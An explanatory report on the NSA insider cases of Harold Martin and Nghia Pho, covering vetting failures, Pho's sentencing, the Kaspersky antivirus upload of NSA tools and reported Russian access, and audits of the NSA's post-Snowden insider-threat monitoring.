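Martin obtained and kept a Top Secret clearance even though officials had other reasons to look at him closely. The New York Times reported in October 2016, in an article i360Gov carried as *N.S.A. Appears to Have Missed Big Red Flags in Suspect's Behavior*, that he had drinking problems, a drunk-driving arrest, two divorces and unpaid tax bills. He had also been charged with computer harassment and had once posed as a police officer in a traffic dispute. The newspaper wrote that, under the clearance rules, such events should have led the agencies to examine him more closely.

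None of this pointed to stolen documents. But if reviewers had judged him unreliable because of his drinking or conduct and withdrawn his clearance, he would have lost the access that let him steal, even if nobody ever found the documents in his house.

A better opportunity came when Martin left the NSA. Unnamed US officials told CNN, in a report reprinted by Gant News, that the agency had asked Booz Allen to remove him from his contract after conflicts with co-workers. CNN could not find out what the conflicts were about, and they may have had nothing to do with security. Booz Allen moved him to a Defense Department contract, where he kept his clearance and went on taking secrets home.

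The vetting system may also have discouraged Martin from getting help. According to emptywheel's 2019 post, his wife told CBS that he had recognized his illness before his arrest but feared he would lose his clearance and his job if he sought treatment. She was speaking in his defense, around the time of his sentencing. Anyone whose career depends on a clearance could plausibly have the same fear, which would give them a reason to hide the problems that reviewers want to know about.

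### The claim that controls were working

Bill Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, defended the government's controls in an Associated Press interview reprinted by Claims Journal (2016). He said the reforms made after Snowden's disclosures were "working very well" and had uncovered improper activity and employees who might need help, but he would not give details. He also acknowledged that a person who decided one day to steal government data would succeed.

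After Manning's disclosures, President Obama set up a task force on insider threats and ordered agencies to look for potential leakers. Most of the technical reforms followed Snowden's disclosures in 2013. CNN reported that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, ended the use of thumb drives in the intelligence agencies, increased monitoring and made wider use of encryption. It also reported that much of Martin's material was older than the Snowden disclosures, so missing that part was not a failure of the newer controls.

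Levine and Ferran (2016), in *NSA Contractor Arrested, Allegedly Took Top Secret Docs*, reported that the FBI's original complaint described six documents produced in 2014. Together with the 2016 documents listed in the charges, they show that Martin was still taking some of the government's most sensitive material about three years after Snowden's leaks.

These dates show that the reforms did not stop Martin, though the reforms might have slowed him down. Investigators told the New York Times that he had started with paper, moved on to CDs and "more recently" used thumb drives. The ban on thumb drives had failed if he was still filling them in 2014, but it may have worked as intended and cut the amount he could carry if he had gone back to paper by then. The public record does not show which of the later documents were digital.

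Evanina said that agencies continuously monitored possible signs of stress in employees, such as a stalled career, divorce or bankruptcy. That is harder to reconcile with the case, because Martin had two divorces, tax debts and a contract that the NSA had ended. Evanina also opposed requiring searches of people's bodies and bags, because he thought they would damage trust among some four million people with clearances. That is a reasonable concern, but a bag search is one of the few controls that can catch someone leaving with paper.

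### Whether an alarm went off

The NSA's systems may have flagged Martin. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert, told the Associated Press that the expanded monitoring should have notified the agency when someone was downloading material. "Maybe it notified them," he said. "We don't know. I kind of doubt it." Lewis was an outsider, and no official has publicly said whether the systems flagged Martin.

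The answer would affect what the agencies needed to fix. They needed better coverage of their computers and exits if no alarm sounded, but more sensors would not have solved the problem if an analyst had dismissed an alarm. Bucalo's statement could not settle this, because he was trying to justify a search and had no need to explain earlier failures. After the arrest, Booz Allen hired Robert Mueller, the former FBI director, to investigate. The company later said it had improved its reviews of new employees and taken steps to keep managers in closer touch with their staff. Marlisa Smith, the NSA's director of security and counterintelligence, told the Associated Press in 2019 that the agency had increased its monitoring of employees since the case, but she did not describe what had gone wrong.

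It is also uncertain whether the NSA would have found Martin without the tip. The Washington Post reported that suspicion fell on him immediately after the Shadow Brokers appeared, because he had had access to the agency's hacking unit, so an internal inquiry might have reached him within weeks. But investigators had not found him earlier, though they had good reason to look for another insider well before August 2016. Top-secret NSA material had appeared online about six times in the three years before October 2016. Government analysts had concluded that it did not come from Snowden's collection, and they believed that at least one more leaker was at large. Still, a search for the source of published documents could easily have missed Martin, who kept his documents at home.

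## What Nghia Pho took home and what it cost the NSA

Pho also kept his material at home, and federal agents seized it in March 2015, seventeen months before the FBI searched Martin's house. The public learned of the case only in October 2017. That month, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA employee sentenced to 66 months for taking home classified info*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian state-backed hackers had stolen NSA tools from Pho's personal computer. *Documents* (Sauter, 2017) reported that prosecutors sent Pho's lawyer a plea offer dated October 11 and that he pleaded guilty on December 1.

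### One charge and no inventory

Pho and prosecutors stipulated in his plea agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, 2017) that he had worked as a developer in TAO from about April 2006 until about 2016. He began removing documents in about 2010 and continued until March 2015. He kept them on paper and in digital form in several places in his house in Ellicott City, Maryland. Many carried standard Top Secret and SCI markings, so he must have known they were classified.

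*Information* (2017), the document in which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland charged Pho, also lists him as working for the NSA into 2016, at least nine months after agents seized the material. Neither document explains why he was still employed. The agency may have suspended his access and kept him on the payroll while it worked out what he had taken.

Pho admitted to one count of willfully keeping national defense information on or about March 9, 2015. His plea agreement does not describe any particular document or explain how he got digital files off a classified computer and past the exits. Martin's plea papers include a line or two on each of the twenty documents in his indictment.

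The government has not published how many bytes or pages Pho took. Prosecutors described the material as "massive troves" in their sentencing memorandum, and the U.S. Department of Justice repeated the phrase when it announced the sentence. This is an advocate's description that nobody outside the government can check. Given the problems with the fifty-terabyte estimate in Martin's case, a vague phrase may be less misleading than a number would have been, but it makes any comparison of the two collections guesswork.

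The plea agreement mentions only "documents and writings", a broad legal phrase that could cover computer code. Admiral Rogers, the NSA director, gave the best official evidence that Pho took hacking tools. He told the judge that the material included a "tremendous volume" of "sophisticated collection tools". Pho wrote software for the unit that used such tools, so he would have had easy access to at least some of them.

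### Performance reviews and a pension

Pho said he took the material home to get promoted. In a letter to the judge, quoted in emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence*, he wrote that he needed extra time and project information he could cut and paste to write a good performance assessment. He planned to retire in 2019. A federal pension depends partly on an employee's highest average pay over three consecutive years, so a late promotion would have raised his pension. He also complained that colleagues were moving up faster than he was.

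According to the Associated Press (2018), Pho, a 68-year-old naturalized citizen from Vietnam, gave much the same account in court, telling the judge he had wanted to work from home and improve his résumé. He denied betraying the country. His lawyer, Robert Bonsib, accepted that the thefts had created risk but said Pho had never tried to pass the documents to anyone.

Prosecutors did not believe the explanation about reviews. They argued that nobody takes classified material home consistently for five years to work on an annual review, and that some of what agents found was unrelated to his job or to any review.

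Five years of removals are weak evidence by themselves against Pho's explanation, since a man who writes a review every year might take papers home every year. The unrelated material is much harder to explain. He might have copied whole folders without sorting them, but he would have had no reason to keep the contents after handing in the review. His retirement plans also fit the later removals better than those of 2010, when he was nine years from leaving. Perhaps he started for the reason he gave and then found it convenient to have everything at home.

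Prosecutors also disputed his claim that he "did handle the information with care". His training had covered how to store and transport classified material and had warned him that merely taking it out of secure rooms could endanger national security. He built tools for breaking into computers, so he knew more than most employees about how intruders get in, yet he stored Top Secret files on an unsecured computer at home.

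His motive matters for detection because an employee who wants a promotion doesn't contact a foreign embassy or receive unexplained money. Counterintelligence officers looking for signs of spying would have had little to notice, and the copying itself was probably the only sign.

### Sixty-six months and the Petraeus comparison

The plea agreement put Pho at level 28 under the federal sentencing guidelines, which means a range of 78 to 97 months for a person with no criminal record. Prosecutors had promised to recommend 96 months and argued that a long sentence would deter others. The defense asked for a much shorter sentence, possibly served at home. Judge George Russell imposed 66 months, a year below the bottom of the range, followed by three years of supervised release.

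Pho had already avoided a much higher sentencing range by pleading guilty. Both sides agreed that prosecutors could have charged his conduct as several counts, and that convictions on those counts would have raised his offense level by five, to 33. That level carries a range of 135 to 168 months, or roughly eleven to fourteen years.

Russell was troubled by the treatment of David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, who had given classified information to his biographer. In 2015 Petraeus admitted to removing and keeping classified material without authorization and to lying about it to the FBI and the CIA, according to the Department of Justice's *Acting US Attorney Jill Westmoreland Rose Statement on the Sentencing*. He received two years of probation and a $100,000 fine. After Bonsib compared Pho's case to Petraeus's, Russell asked from the bench, "Did he do one day in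 prison?" He also wondered whether the powerful win over the powerless.

The comparison with Petraeus favors Pho on personal blame, because Petraeus shared secrets with someone who had no right to them and then lied to investigators, and prosecutors accused Pho of neither. It is less persuasive on harm, because Pho took material for years and left hacking tools on a computer connected to the internet. Russell seems to have given weight to both points. He called Pho's actions "extraordinarily serious" and rejected the idea that they were an isolated mistake, but he still gave Pho a much shorter sentence than prosecutors wanted.

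### What Rogers told the judge

The NSA (2018) described its losses in a three-page letter that Rogers signed on March 5, 2018. Prosecutors attached it to their sentencing memorandum that September. The court kept it sealed, but Josh Gerstein, a Politico reporter, obtained a copy, as emptywheel's *Trust* (2022) recounts.

Pho kept removing files for almost a year after Rogers took charge of the NSA in April 2014. In his letter about sentencing, Rogers wrote that the agency reinforces employees' obligations with recurring training, awareness campaigns and "security measures", but he did not explain why those measures had missed Pho. He did not need to for a sentencing letter, and he had little reason to volunteer an explanation.

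Foreign targets communicate in many ways and keep changing them, and each change can cut off a source of intelligence. According to Rogers, Pho had put at risk techniques that let the NSA adapt to these changes. He called them "force multipliers" because they work in many settings and against many kinds of target. The NSA could therefore lose much more than its operations at the time, since it was counting on the same techniques to regain access later.

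Under Rogers's rule, the government must often treat material as compromised once it has lost what he called "positive control" of it. An agency has positive control of a document when it knows where the document is and who can access it. Strict storage rules exist to preserve that knowledge. Once someone breaks them, the government can no longer be certain that the material is still secret and has to take remedial action, which may mean changing or abandoning a program.

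Rogers said the response depends on the type and volume of the material. A single printout in a locked drawer might only need to be retrieved. Pho, by contrast, had a large number of tools in digital form on devices connected to the internet, and someone could have copied them from anywhere in the world without disturbing the originals. Rogers wrote that the agency had to abandon some important initiatives, which was expensive and hurt its operations.

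An agency might abandon a tool on suspicion alone, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that using the tool for another year gains the agency one unit of intelligence if the target knows nothing about it, but loses twenty if the target has a copy, because the target can trace the agency's other operations or feed it false information. The agency then does better to stop once the chance that the target has the tool exceeds about 5 percent. If the tool was on a machine connected to the internet for years, investigators would struggle to show that the chance was lower than that, because a skilled intruder might have left no traces.

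*Actual or Potential Compromise of Classified Information*, a chapter of a former Defense Department regulation, already required officials who knew of a compromise to assess the damage, limit its effects, and try to recover the material. Rogers's argument goes further because it justifies giving up a program before anyone knows of a compromise.

### Accounting for everything exposed

The NSA also had to work out what Pho had exposed. Rogers called this an "arduous task" that was "tremendously expensive" and diverted resources from intelligence work, including the development of new collection methods. He gave no figure in dollars or staff time.

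Besides listing the files, analysts would have needed to find out which operations relied on each tool, whether other tools shared its code, and what a foreign service could learn by studying it. They also could not have assumed that the seized devices held everything Pho had taken, since he might have deleted files or thrown away a drive. Without reliable records of what he had copied at work, almost five years of removals would have been very hard to reconstruct. The letter does not say whether the NSA had such records.

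The plea agreement treats the cost of this inquiry as a separate harm and allowed prosecutors to tell the judge about the money and staff the government had spent investigating "the totality of information" in Pho's possession. Pho also agreed to repay the full losses of his victims, including the NSA. A restitution order would have publicly put a dollar figure on at least part of the damage, but the announcement of his sentence does not mention one.

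Rogers's last category was lost trust. The NSA depends on other intelligence agencies, the military and foreign governments to share secrets with it, and he warned that they would weigh the breach when deciding what to share. He compared the disruption to stopping surgeons mid-operation to check whether an instrument is sterile. The loss of trust is the hardest of his claims to assess. Partners may well have become more cautious, but by then they had also seen Snowden's disclosures and the Shadow Brokers' releases, so it would be difficult to isolate Pho's effect.

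### Whether an adversary had the files

Rogers wrote in the letter that Pho had placed techniques "at risk" and had "subjected those materials to compromise", but he did not state that a foreign government had obtained Pho's files. Officials used stronger language at the sentencing. Robert Hur, the US attorney, said that Pho had "compromised" some of the country's most closely held types of intelligence, and John Demers, an assistant attorney general, said that some capabilities had become unusable. Even these statements do not establish that anyone had stolen the tools, because a tool also becomes unusable if the agency considers it too risky to use.

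On Rogers's account, the NSA would have suffered much of this harm even if no adversary had touched Pho's computer. The argument is convincing, but Pho's case is an imperfect test of it. By March 2018 the press had reported that Russian intelligence had the files, and the NSA may have known far more than it could tell a court. The silence in the letter may simply reflect a need to protect whatever the agency had learned. If the NSA had firm evidence of a theft, it would have abandoned the tools for that reason, and the public cannot tell which initiatives it gave up as a precaution.

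The government has since applied the same reasoning to a case in which it had not established that anyone else had seen the material. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for a Partial Stay Pending Appeal* (September 2022) quoted Rogers's sentence about positive control in a footnote. Prosecutors were asking a court to let them keep using about a hundred classified records that agents had seized from former president Donald Trump. They explained that the government first had to assess how likely it was that others had accessed the records, and that intelligence agencies would then consider whether to treat particular sources and methods as compromised.

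This procedure is more gradual than Rogers's letter might suggest, because an investigation comes before any decision to abandon a program. emptywheel overstated the footnote by reading it to mean that agencies have to act as if the files were already compromised. According to the motion, agents had also found empty folders with classified banners, and the FBI would have to find out what the folders had held and whether it was lost.

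## How files on Pho's home computer reached Kaspersky and, reportedly, Russian intelligence

Rogers told Pho's judge that NSA hacking tools had been on devices connected to the internet, but did not say whether anyone had copied them. In October 2017, reporters citing unnamed officials wrote that Russian hackers had obtained an NSA worker's files with the help of the Kaspersky Lab antivirus program on his home computer. Kaspersky responded that its software had copied hacking tools and apparently classified documents from an American customer. It said it had deleted the documents and found no sign that they had gone further.

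Both sides therefore agree that files went from a home computer to Kaspersky, a Moscow company, but not on what happened to them next. No public court document resolves that dispute or even confirms that the computer was Pho's.

### Why antivirus software would copy an NSA tool

Antivirus software needs access to almost everything on a computer, because malicious code can hide in any file. It compares files with signatures, which are patterns the maker's analysts have found in malicious programs they have studied. When a file matches, the software blocks or removes it and reports the match to the maker. If the customer has accepted terms that allow it, the software may also send the file itself, so that analysts can use it to improve their signatures.

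Since March 2014, Kaspersky's analysts had been investigating a family of advanced hacking tools. They called its makers the Equation Group, which outside researchers widely believe to be the NSA. Programmers usually build new versions of a tool on older code, so an antivirus signature for the old code can match a version that nobody has used yet. The antivirus software would flag the tool on its developer's computer just as it would on a victim's.

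A match can also expose files that are not malicious. Criminals use archives, which pack many files into one, to deliver malware. If one program in an archive matches a signature, the software may upload the whole archive, including any documents. The archive may also hold source code, the text that programmers write and then convert into a working program. Source code is much easier to understand than the finished program, so it is more useful to anyone trying to defend against the program or copy it.

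Some signatures work without alerting the user. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), reprinted from the Washington Post, describes these "silent signatures" as a standard industry technique. A Kaspersky spokeswoman told the newspaper that companies use them to check detections and reduce false alarms. Two industry officials said someone could also write one to search for classified documents by keyword.

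The NSA banned its analysts from using Kaspersky's software at work, largely because the agency had itself exploited antivirus programs for foreign hacking, according to *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. The ban did not protect files that an employee had taken home.

### What officials told reporters

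Lubold and Harris first reported the theft in the Wall Street Journal on October 5 (*Russian Hackers Stole NSA Data on U.S. Cyber Defense*, 2017). Their sources said hackers working for the Russian government had stolen details of how the NSA breaks into foreign networks, the code it uses, and how it defends networks in the United States. The hackers appeared to have targeted the man who had the files after identifying them through his use of Kaspersky's software.

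Five days later, the New York Times reported that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014 and watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of US intelligence programs. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation. According to the newspaper's sources, the Russian operation had stolen classified documents from an NSA employee's home computer. It was unclear whether Kaspersky's founder or staff had taken part.

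The Washington Post's account was narrower. Its sources said the Israelis had found NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network and told the NSA in 2015. An NSA investigation then found that the Russian government had the tools, but the Post wrote that nobody had publicly established how it got them. Kaspersky has since confirmed that it had such tools, but finding them there is very different from watching Russian hackers search through its software.

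### What Kaspersky found in its records

Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*, published in November 2017, describes how the company's investigators searched old alerts for the names of Equation signatures. Some test signatures had produced huge numbers of false alarms, and one had fired almost 1.5 million times in September 2014 alone. So the investigators started with the rarest alerts and worked down the list until they reached a computer where a single signature had fired many times in a short period.

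Nineteen Equation signatures had matched files on that computer. The software had detected 37 unique files and 218 objects in all, including programs and the archives that contained them. Kaspersky dated the incident from September 11 to November 17, 2014.

The files' locations indicated that the user had plugged in one or more removable drives. If the user was Pho, this is the most specific public evidence of how he handled digital material, but it does not show how the files left the NSA, because he could have copied them to those drives at home.

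The software automatically uploaded the files it had flagged, including a 7zip archive. An analyst found that the archive contained Equation programs, what looked like source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who asked staff to delete the archive. In a summary of its investigation, Kaspersky Lab (2017) said staff did so within days and that the company had not shared the archive with anyone. The company kept the malicious programs, which it uses to improve its detection. It did not mention warning the US government in either publication, although it reportedly tipped off the NSA about Martin two years after finding the archive.

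Kaspersky also suggested another way the files could have left the computer. On October 4, 2014, the user ran a setup program from a pirated copy of Microsoft Office 2013. It installed Mokes, also called Smoke Bot, a backdoor that lets an outsider get into a computer remotely. Mokes had been on sale in Russian criminal forums since 2011. During the incident, the servers that controlled it were registered under an apparently Chinese name.

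Kaspersky reasoned that the user must have turned off its antivirus software, because the software would otherwise have stopped the installation. Once the software was running again, it detected the backdoor and blocked it from contacting a known control server. Kaspersky could not tell how long the computer had been unprotected. Equation tools had been on the computer since at least September 11, so an intruder could have found them.

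Kaspersky listed 121 other malware alerts from the same computer and argued that they also pointed to possible access by strangers. Much of that list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes password-extraction programs and attack code for several operating systems, which a professional hacker might keep on purpose. The company acknowledged that it couldn't determine whether any of this malware had been running while its product was off.

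### Whether the computer was Pho's

Kaspersky did not identify the user. It said its software anonymizes some customer data, and it knew only that the user's internet address apparently belonged to a group Verizon used in and around Baltimore. Pho lived in that area and wrote hacking tools for a living, but some of his colleagues presumably did too.

The link to Pho comes from anonymous officials, who told the New York Times on the day he pleaded guilty that he had installed Kaspersky's antivirus software at home and that Russian hackers were believed to have exploited it. Equipo Nizkor's *Former N.S.A. Employee Pleads Guilty to Taking Classified Information* reproduces the article.

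The public court papers don't confirm that files from Pho's computer reached Kaspersky or Russian intelligence. Neither Kaspersky nor Russia is mentioned in the facts Pho stipulated with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, the National Security Agency's letter to his judge, or the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of his sentence, *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. BuzzFeed News' *An NSA Hacker's Guilty Plea Closes A Chapter In The Kaspersky Saga* pointed out the omission when he pleaded guilty. Krebs on Security (2017), a cybersecurity news site, also noted that neither the charging document nor the press release explained what had happened to the files after he took them home.

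At the sentencing hearing, lawyers said little about what had left Pho's control or where it had gone, according to a Politico report that emptywheel quoted. A supplement to the plea agreement is sealed, so the judge may have known more than the public does.

The man in the newspaper reports was probably Pho. The location and type of work match, and Rogers wrote that Pho's tools had been on internet-connected devices. Lubold and Harris called the man a contractor, but the other two newspapers correctly described him as an NSA employee. Pho told the court, "I do not send anything to anybody or on the internet." He could have believed that even if the computer was his, because Kaspersky's software uploaded flagged files automatically.

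### The conflict over dates

The Wall Street Journal's sources put the incident in 2015, while Kaspersky's records put it in 2014. Combining the accounts gives this sequence:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Israeli spies enter Kaspersky's network | New York Times, in the Anchorage Daily News |
| September 11, 2014 | Kaspersky's software flags Equation tools on the US computer | Kaspersky Lab |
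| October 4, 2014 | The user installs the backdoor | Kaspersky Lab |
| November 17, 2014 | Kaspersky's end date for the incident | Kaspersky Lab |
| March 2015 | Pho stops removing material | U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland |
| 2015, month unknown | Israel warns the NSA | Washington Post, in the Los Angeles Times |
| 2015, month unknown | Russian hackers steal the files | Lubold and Harris |
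| Mid-2015 | Kaspersky discovers the intrusion into its network | New York Times, in the Anchorage Daily News |
| Spring 2016 | Someone discovers the theft | Lubold and Harris |

Kaspersky concluded that the reporters' sources had probably confused the dates. It found no similar incident in 2015, 2016 or 2017, which supports that explanation.

But the two dates could also refer to separate events. Kaspersky's software may have uploaded the archive in 2014, and hackers who learned of the alerts may have broken into the computer in 2015 to take the rest of the files. Kaspersky's records would show the upload but could easily contain no trace of a later theft by other means. If agents took Pho's devices around March 9, 2015, the date of the offense in his plea agreement, the hackers would have had less than ten weeks in 2015 to break in.

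The discovery in spring 2016 is harder to explain. The government may have realized then that Russia had the files, a year after finding them in Pho's house. That would reconcile the Wall Street Journal's account with the court papers. It fits less well with the Washington Post's report, whose sources described an NSA investigation that began right after the Israeli warning in 2015.

### What each side could see

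Kaspersky could check its own alerts and stored files, but not what Russian intelligence possessed. Its finding that nothing had left its network is also weak evidence, because the Israeli intruders had spent months there before an engineer noticed unusual activity. Kaspersky reported in June 2015 that the intruders seemed especially interested in its research on government hacking, including the Equation Group. If they saw the NSA's tools, as the Washington Post reported, at least one foreign intelligence service had reached the files without the company noticing, and another could have done the same.

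Deleting the archive destroyed the best record of its contents. But an innocent company would also have had good reason to delete another country's secrets, and Kaspersky says it now requires its analysts to do so.

The Israelis had a view from inside Kaspersky's network, but screenshots are easy to misread. Kaspersky gave the example of a signature that one of its analysts wrote in 2015 to detect TeamSpy, an unrelated spying program that stole files with words such as "secret" and "pass" in their names. The signature had to contain those words, so someone secretly watching the analyst's screen might have thought that Kaspersky was searching for secret files.

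This explanation is more plausible for a word like "secret" than for the code names of US intelligence programs. Kaspersky could still have had an innocent reason to search for code names, because programmers sometimes leave internal names in their finished tools, and malware analysts look for such traces. But that would not explain the most damaging claim in the New York Times story, that the search results were going to Russian intelligence systems. Outsiders can't assess that claim without the Israeli documentation.

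According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (2017), US agencies set up controlled experiments to see whether Kaspersky's software would react to apparently classified material. The results persuaded officials that someone was using the software to find such material. An upload would be strong evidence against Kaspersky if the agencies used only documents with classification markings, but it would be normal antivirus behavior if they used hacking tools.

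### How the files could have reached Russia

Russian intelligence could have obtained the files without Kaspersky's help, either by hacking the company as the Israelis did or by placing an agent on its staff. Customer data also passed through Russian internet providers, which are subject to a state surveillance system called SORM. Kaspersky said it encrypted this data. Andrei Soldatov, an expert on Russian surveillance, told the Washington Post he was very skeptical that encryption kept the government out, since Kaspersky needed a license from the FSB, Russia's security service, to handle encrypted information.

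The National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for senior US officials, went further in a classified report in September 2017. According to the Washington Post, the Council concluded that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. That finding doesn't establish that the FSB took these files.

An intruder could have used the backdoor to take the files without Kaspersky's involvement. However, nobody has shown that an intruder took anything this way, and criminals running a common backdoor would have had to notice that one of their victims was an NSA developer. Kaspersky also had an obvious interest in raising the possibility.

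Kaspersky also had a lot of money at stake, since $374 million of its $633 million in annual sales came from the United States and Western Europe. The company used some non-Russian analysts working outside Russia to make its investigation more credible, but they still worked for Kaspersky.

US officials had reasons to emphasize Russian spying. The government had ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's software only weeks before, and reports of Russian spying helped justify that order. The reports also drew attention away from the NSA's failure to stop an employee from taking its tools home for years. The three newspapers may have shared sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

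The upload is the best-supported part of the story, because Kaspersky admitted it despite the embarrassment. Russia plausibly obtained the files, and officials told several reporters that it did, but no official has published evidence. The case that Kaspersky knowingly helped is weaker still.

### How the NSA learned of Pho's loss

According to the Washington Post, the Israeli warning prompted a search that narrowed to a TAO employee who used Kaspersky's software at home. If that is how the NSA found Pho, the warning must have come in the first weeks of 2015. This is possible because the Israelis had been inside Kaspersky's network since 2014. In that case, the NSA would have learned about Pho from outsiders, as it reportedly did about Martin. Kaspersky's software had flagged the tools about six months before Pho's removals ended.

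Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* gives a competing account, attributing Pho's capture to an NSA "sweep" after the Shadow Brokers leaks. The Hacker News (2018) wrote that he was arrested in 2015 following those leaks. That is impossible because the Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, seventeen months after Pho had stopped removing files.

The timing also counts against a search for the source of the Shadow Brokers' tools. In November 2016, SecurityWeek relayed a Washington Post report that a breach by a TAO employee had come to light in 2015 and that the suspect was under arrest. The Wall Street Journal dated the discovery to spring 2016, which was still before the leaks. Pho was almost certainly not caught in such a search.

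The leaks may still have changed how investigators understood Pho's case. emptywheel's *On the Timing of the Nghia Hoang Pho Plea* (2017) speculated that Martin had begun cooperating and had helped the government see that Pho might be a source of the tools. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of repeated postponements in Martin's case and a plea offer to Pho dated six days after the first Wall Street Journal story. The New York Times had reported in October 2017 that the Kaspersky breach did not appear to be related to the Shadow Brokers. The Hacker News noted that neither the NSA nor the Justice Department had publicly connected Pho to the group.

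### The US ban on Kaspersky

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to find and remove Kaspersky's products from their networks, with a 90-day deadline. The New York Times reported that the order relied largely on intelligence from the Israeli intrusion. The order came about two years after the warning. Officials may have wanted to protect the Israeli operation or may have needed time to test the claims. In the meantime, the FBI privately warned major companies about the software.

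Congress then passed a broader ban on federal use, effective October 1, 2018. Kaspersky challenged both measures. In its complaint against the law, Kaspersky Lab (2018) said department officials had testified that there was no conclusive evidence the company had ever facilitated a breach of government information systems. That testimony would not cover Pho's case, because his home computer was not a government system.

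On November 30, 2018, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Kaspersky in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the judges found that Congress's ban was a security precaution, not an unconstitutional punishment, and dismissed the challenge to the removal order because canceling it would not have helped Kaspersky while the ban remained in force. The ruling was therefore more limited than *Kaspersky Helps the NSA* (Rosenzweig, 2019) suggested when it said the court had upheld the order. The court did not need to decide whether Kaspersky had ever passed files to Russia.

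In 2024 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to private customers. Kaspersky may no longer sell antivirus software or cybersecurity services in the United States or to Americans, according to the *BOD 17-01* page of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Unlike the 2017 order, this ban has no exceptions.

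## What auditors found about monitoring inside the NSA and the CIA

Pho took classified files out of the NSA and kept them on his home computer. The court papers contain little about the safeguards that he and Martin got past. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from the inside and also report to Congress, have published more. So has the CIA, which had hacking tools stolen by an insider in 2016.

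### Rules written after WikiLeaks

Pho had been carrying classified material home from the NSA in his bag or pockets for about a year when President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on October 7, 2011. The White House traced the order to a committee that began work after the WikiLeaks disclosures. The order required every agency with access to classified networks to run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, covering both staff and contractors. According to the text in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), the NSA's director and the secretary of defense would jointly develop technical safeguards for classified networks and check whether agencies complied.

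The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* set more detailed requirements on November 21, 2012. Agencies had 180 days, until about May 20, 2013, to set up a program. They had to be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks. They also had to give their insider-threat staff access to print logs, records of unauthorized removable media, building entry records and personnel files, so that one office could compare what a person was copying with what else was going on in his life.

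On paper, this covered much of what Martin and Pho were doing. But the 180-day deadline applied to establishing a program and approving a written policy, and an agency could do both while doing very little monitoring. The standards didn't specify how often anyone had to look at the logs or mention searching bags at the exit.

Pho kept taking material for 22 months after the deadline, and Martin for more than three years. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) credited agencies with "considerable progress" toward the goal of the 2011 order, which suggests that some had still not reached it.

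### Forty measures after Snowden

The Defense Department's inspector general later estimated that Snowden took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, so he was copying files for most or all of the 180 days. In June 2013 the NSA responded with a campaign called Secure the Net, which eventually included 40 initiatives to tighten control of computers and data and to increase oversight of staff. The director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

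At Congress's request, the inspector general audited the National Security Agency between January and July 2016, while Martin was still taking secrets home. The audit report is dated August 29, two days after the FBI searched his house. A redacted version came out in June 2017 in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, as Government Executive (2017) reported. According to the summary in FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), the agency had failed to put in place all the protections needed against another breach like Snowden's.

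The auditors chose seven initiatives that they thought carried the highest risk, and visited four sites. All seven related to privileged access, which means more control over a computer system than ordinary work requires. System administrators, as Snowden had been, have this access because they configure and maintain the machines, and it can let them reach files unrelated to their jobs.

| Initiative | What the auditors found |
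|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers, each with limited access | Implemented |
| Count the administrators and remove access that people did not need | Implemented |
| Require two authorized people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly implemented; server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Make administrators prove their identity in two separate ways | Partly implemented; some high-risk users left out |
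| Monitor the activities of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people authorized to transfer data on removable media | Not effectively implemented; the number rose |

The government blacked out nearly everything the auditors wrote about monitoring. The remaining text shows that three years after Snowden's leaks, the NSA had not fully implemented the technology for overseeing privileged users. The auditors recommended automated monitoring of all system and network administrators. The NSA agreed in general, but in its reply it did not commit to monitoring everyone with privileged access. The number left unmonitored could have been anywhere from a handful to most of them.

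### Reductions that the NSA could not document

The NSA needed to know how many privileged users it had before it could reduce the number, but in June 2013 it did not know. Officials told the auditors that they had relied on a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. That summer the agency took privileged access away from some users and made them apply by email to get it back. Its records marked the initiative as complete in July 2013. The auditors repeatedly asked for the number of privileged users before and after the initiative but never got it, so they pieced together a history from old emails. It showed that the number rose steadily once people started re-enrolling.

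The NSA had a similar problem with data transfer agents, the people it authorizes to move data on and off its systems with removable media. Its list of them, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. In January 2014 the NSA made all of them reapply. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the old total, and it counted the difference as a reduction. The number of agents then grew for twelve months, until March 2015, the month investigators seized the material in Pho's house. The deputy chief information officer said the agency had been trying to vet the agents, not to reduce their number.

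This finding about removable media is probably the most relevant to Martin and Pho. A data transfer agent has a legitimate reason to plug in a drive, so software that blocks drives for everyone else must allow the agent's, and whoever reads the log must judge whether each transfer was proper. Every additional agent makes the log harder to review. Nobody has said publicly whether Martin or Pho held this authority. If one of them did, his copying may have looked routine. If neither did, any drive they used at work was unauthorized, yet its use did not lead to their detection.

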